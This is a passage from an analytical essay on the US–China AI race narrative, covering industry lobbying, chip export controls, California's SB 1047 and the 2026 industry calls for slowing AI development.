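These initiatives show that some people in China discuss the risks, but not that any Chinese company has had to test a dangerous model or hold one back. China has binding rules on generative AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh praised after Bletchley, but they also serve censorship. He and Loke acknowledge that the country lacked a broad, foundational AI law.

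Some of the announcements may still become law, since the 2024 Resolution led within a year to an act promising private businesses stronger protection. Progress on AI has been slower, and the AI law still hadn't passed two years after work on it began. That is a weak record, but it isn't enough to support the American argument, which depends on China being more reckless than the United States. Trump had dropped his predecessor's executive order, and Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI either.

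Some Chinese experts also worry about the most serious risks from AI. The new association's framework proposes cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks", and Yi Zeng's chapter in the collection edited by Rangeley and Fairfax is about red lines against existential risks.

Concern of this kind supports part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case but complicates the rest. People who think AI could threaten human survival no longer see it as just another technology, like electricity. They might want to slow down, or they might decide that they can't leave it to the Americans.

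### The cooperation at stake

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that there is "far more scope for cooperation than is often understood", and that China has a strong appetite for it. The obstacles they cite include the exclusion of Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes, and the US government's decision to put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named. Yi Zeng belonged to that academy when he and Ó hÉigeartaigh published their 2020 paper. Exclusions like these look prudent if only one side can win, because anything a rival learns helps it win.

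That reasoning is weakest for research on safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that joint research would make it more likely that whoever first deploys superintelligence knows how to align it with the goals its makers intend. If a misaligned system could threaten everyone, Americans would be safer if a Chinese lab knew how to avoid building one. But some methods for making a model do what people want also make it more useful, so governments would have to choose carefully what to share.

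Events in 2026 partly tested the claim that the race narrative shuts out cooperation. In early May, Transformer noted a report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Scott Bessent leading for the United States. Days earlier, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue later that month. Race rhetoric evidently doesn't stop governments from talking, even when the official leading the talks uses it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had claimed only that it "hamstrings" the prospects for cooperation.

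It may do so by shaping what the two sides talk about. If each believes that only one can win, the talks are likely to turn to chips and market access, where one side's gain can look like the other's loss. Safety is a better subject for the talks, because neither government would gain from the other losing control of its AI.

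## 2025 and 2026: Industry lobbying, "democratic AI" and export controls

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that American actors had built almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. *When the Chips are Down* (2026), written with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who these actors were and what they wanted. It traces how the technology industry used the race narrative to argue for military partnerships, export controls (US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them) and lighter regulation. Liu based much of the Transformer article on this paper.

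### From an AGI race to a diffusion race

Companies used the story of Chinese competition early on. According to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the misuse of Facebook users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, he warned that Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors if senators restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

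Under President Biden, winning the competition with China came to mean reaching AGI first. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the administration greatly expanded the controls in October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month later. After worry about AGI spread among senior officials, slowing China down by denying it chips became the centre of American policy.

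Trump's officials, several of whom doubted that AGI was near, instead measured victory by the diffusion of American technology. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. The chipmaker Nvidia called the controls "misguided". In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited other countries' access to American technology. In January 2026, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the government stopped presuming that it would refuse exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing them case by case.

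The race narrative thus served to justify both withholding chips from China and selling them. The choice between the two depended on other things, such as how soon officials expected AGI. Liu also points to officials' ties to companies. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. His colleague Sriram Krishnan had come from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and another colleague, Michael Kratsios, from Scale AI, which does AI work for the Pentagon. These ties show that the industry had access to the White House, but not that any official changed a policy because of them. Rendall and colleagues think the looser chip rules suggest that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either.

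### California's safety bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Liu calls it the first American proposal of its kind. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, funded a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". If the bill failed, developers and their investors would avoid the cost of the tests and the legal risk of getting them wrong.

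Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The campaign against the bill had included a warning about China, but Newsom's stated reason gives little sign that the warning persuaded him.

A year later, opponents of regulation used the same argument in Congress to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The leader of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", according to Lawfare, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran its own advertisements about the race on Facebook and television.

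Samm Sacks told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything will get it done. The moratorium is a counterexample, since the Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 to 1. The industry kept using the China argument. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. Its aims include opposing policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

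### OpenAI and "democratic AI"

In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and, according to Liu, invoked it in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI also presented its products as "democratic AI", the alternative to the authoritarian AI that China would build.

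OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by the government, relief from state regulation, and freedom to train its models on copyrighted work. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use this data and American ones couldn't, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke quote that line in The Wire China as an example of how companies use the race to argue for what they want. Freedom to train on copyrighted work would have saved OpenAI money and legal trouble, at the expense of authors and publishers who wanted payment.

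OpenAI got much of what it asked for. In its Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to speed up the building of AI infrastructure and government purchases of AI, and to discourage states from regulating AI. The plan did not address copyright. Here too, the lobbying is easier to document than its effect, because the administration already favoured deregulation and had close ties to many companies besides OpenAI.

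The phrase "democratic AI" is partly accurate. Chinese models censor sensitive political topics, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke acknowledge, and a world that relied on them would find some facts harder to learn. But the phrase also suggests that a company's AI is democratic because the company is in a democracy. Voters control AI companies through the laws their representatives pass, and OpenAI was asking for relief from some of those laws. Granting that request would have made OpenAI less accountable to the public, even if American models are preferable to Chinese ones.

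Vice President JD Vance applied the same contrast to foreign policy when he warned European allies against "partnering with such regimes", which makes their choice of supplier a test of loyalty. Security can be a good reason to avoid Chinese equipment, but American companies benefit from the warning whether or not that reason applies to a particular product.

### Contracts with the Pentagon

The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the race narrative to press for a larger Pentagon budget for AI to counter China. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell him that America must win "the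 AI War".

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022.

These are the clearest gains in Liu's account, because the companies that asked for the spending also received some of it. But Wang spoke to the subcommittee in 2023, a year after Scale AI won its contract, so that testimony can't have won it. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to buy AI, and had been asking technology companies for help since at least 2019. The companies probably reinforced a belief the Pentagon already held.

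### What Ó hÉigeartaigh has said about export controls

Most of what he has said about the controls is in his article with Loke. They write that the Biden administration's export controls and Diffusion Rule were "reportedly motivated in part" by the goal of beating China to AGI, and argue that China isn't racing for it. If they are right, the controls lose one of their justifications. But in October 2022 the administration also cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, concerns that don't depend on AGI.

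Liu writes that concern about AGI partly drove the policy, but that key members of the administration became increasingly worried about it only after ChatGPT came out. The October 2022 rules were already in force by then, so the race to AGI explains the later tightening better than it explains the original rules.

In a list of obstacles to cooperation, he and Loke also report American experts' argument that the controls make it harder to work with China on AI governance. They don't develop the argument themselves.

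Ó hÉigeartaigh has separately said that chip sales affect competitiveness far more than safety rules do. Supporters of strict controls could use this to argue against selling chips, but people who favor sales could also use it to argue that the country can adopt safety rules without losing much competitiveness. He does not say in any of these statements whether the United States should keep the controls.

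### Comparing chip sales with safety rules

Estimates of computing power provide a rough check on the remark about competitiveness. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power and that its lead is growing.

If a safety rule forced American companies to spend a tenth of their computing power on tests (an invented figure, meant to be high), the American lead would fall from 10:1 to 9:1. If there were no such rule, but chips amounting to 1% of American computing power went to China instead, America would have 9.9 units and China 1.1, which is also 9:1. A chip that goes to China therefore reduces the lead ten times as much as a chip used for testing.

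The quantities on sale could easily be that large. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, David Feith compares production of roughly 6.89 million advanced chips in 2026 with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Both figures are in units of Nvidia's B300 chip, to allow for differences in quality. Selling China 3% of the larger output would give it more computing power than Huawei adds in a year, even on the higher estimate. Feith wants strict controls, but he notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have themselves called the shortage of advanced chips their major constraint.

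The comparison works for rules that cost money or use computing power, but less well for rules that delay releases. If Chinese models were six months behind and a rule delayed every American release by six months, the American lead in released models would disappear while the lead in chips stayed the same. SB 1047 would have required tests, which need not take nearly that long.

The remark also assumes that competitiveness means the ability to build the best models. People who think the race is about diffusion can argue that chip sales make America more competitive. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, which would profit from the sales, sees an opportunity to spread American technology around the world, though she agrees that the most advanced chips should stay under control (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025)).

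### Whether the controls make AI safer

Some people support export controls for safety reasons. In a post describing two possible worlds in 2028, the AI company Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it tightens the controls and defends its lead. A country that is behind has more to gain from an agreement that both sides slow down, and the leader, if it is well ahead, can spend a few months on tests without being overtaken.

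Critics expect the opposite effect. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the 2022 controls as the defensive half of an American strategy whose other half was to help US companies reach AGI. Beijing could then see an offer to limit AI together as a way to keep China permanently behind. Controls also give China a reason to develop its own chips, which would eventually weaken the leverage Anthropic wants to keep.

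Neither side can easily prove its case from events so far. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 shows that nearly four years of controls hadn't made talks impossible. But the United States had loosened the controls by then, so a critic can credit the loosening for the talks, while a supporter can say that China agreed to talk because it still lacked chips.

The case for export controls is incomplete without a plan for using the lead, because being ahead doesn't give anyone more time to test if American companies keep going as fast as they can. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, the controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

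The dispute also depends on how close AGI is. An article from the think tank Brookings defends looser controls on the grounds that superintelligence isn't imminent and AI progress has plateaued. That premise is out of date, because in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By the Brookings article's reasoning, faster progress strengthens the case for controls. It also weakens the objection that China isn't trying to build AGI, because a government can change its goals much faster than it can acquire a few million chips.

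### Belief, self-interest and the role of safety funders

Many people who make the race argument believe it, and Liu accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". People can also profit from an argument they believe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. The fund is some evidence that he believes what he wrote.

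An argument can be true even if it benefits the people who make it, so evidence about lobbying can't show that China isn't racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case on that point has to rest on what China is doing. The lobbying does affect how far to trust people who can't show their evidence. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated foreign threats. Altman's 2017 claim fits the comparison well. Officials should want to see the evidence before paying someone who reports a secret Chinese project and asks for billions in the same conversation.

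People worried about catastrophic risks from AI also promoted the race narrative, which is a harder problem for the paper's account. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks, funded RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the research organisations that Liu thinks shaped Biden's policy. WIRED traced the work on the 2022 controls to people including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. These people were not selling chips, and the controls they supported reduced Nvidia's sales. The claim in Liu's headline, that Silicon Valley sold Washington the idea of a race, therefore fits the Trump years better than the Biden years.

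Anthropic belongs partly with this group. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Tarun Chhabra (2025), whom WIRED also named, told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. But it gave up some business in September 2025, when it barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using its models.

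Liu distinguishes Anthropic from the companies that oppose the export controls, and none of the article's examples of lobbying against regulation involves Anthropic. After SB 1047 was amended, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It shared OpenAI's fear of China but didn't conclude that the United States had to forgo safety rules.

Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, edits Transformer. The article discloses the funding and describes the foundation's part in spreading the race narrative. This is mildly reassuring, since a writer protecting the funder would have left both out.

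### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people at the leading companies began asking for slower development. In July, employees signed a letter calling for international coordination and for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Fortune (2026) contrasted the letter with the long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer". Days later, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

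Trump answered the next day, while visiting his golf resort in Ireland. He acknowledged a need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on "negative forces". He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)).

Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't appear to have responded publicly to these calls. They complicate the account of the race narrative as a tool of industry, because the president used it against the heads of companies that had helped to spread it. In 2017 Altman had told officials about a Chinese AGI project, and in 2025 his company had invoked China throughout its submission, but by September 2026 he was asking for a slowdown.

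The president's government had been less consistent than his answer. Earlier that summer, according to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two of its newest models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The administration was willing to hold back an American company's best models when it saw a reason to, even while competing with China.
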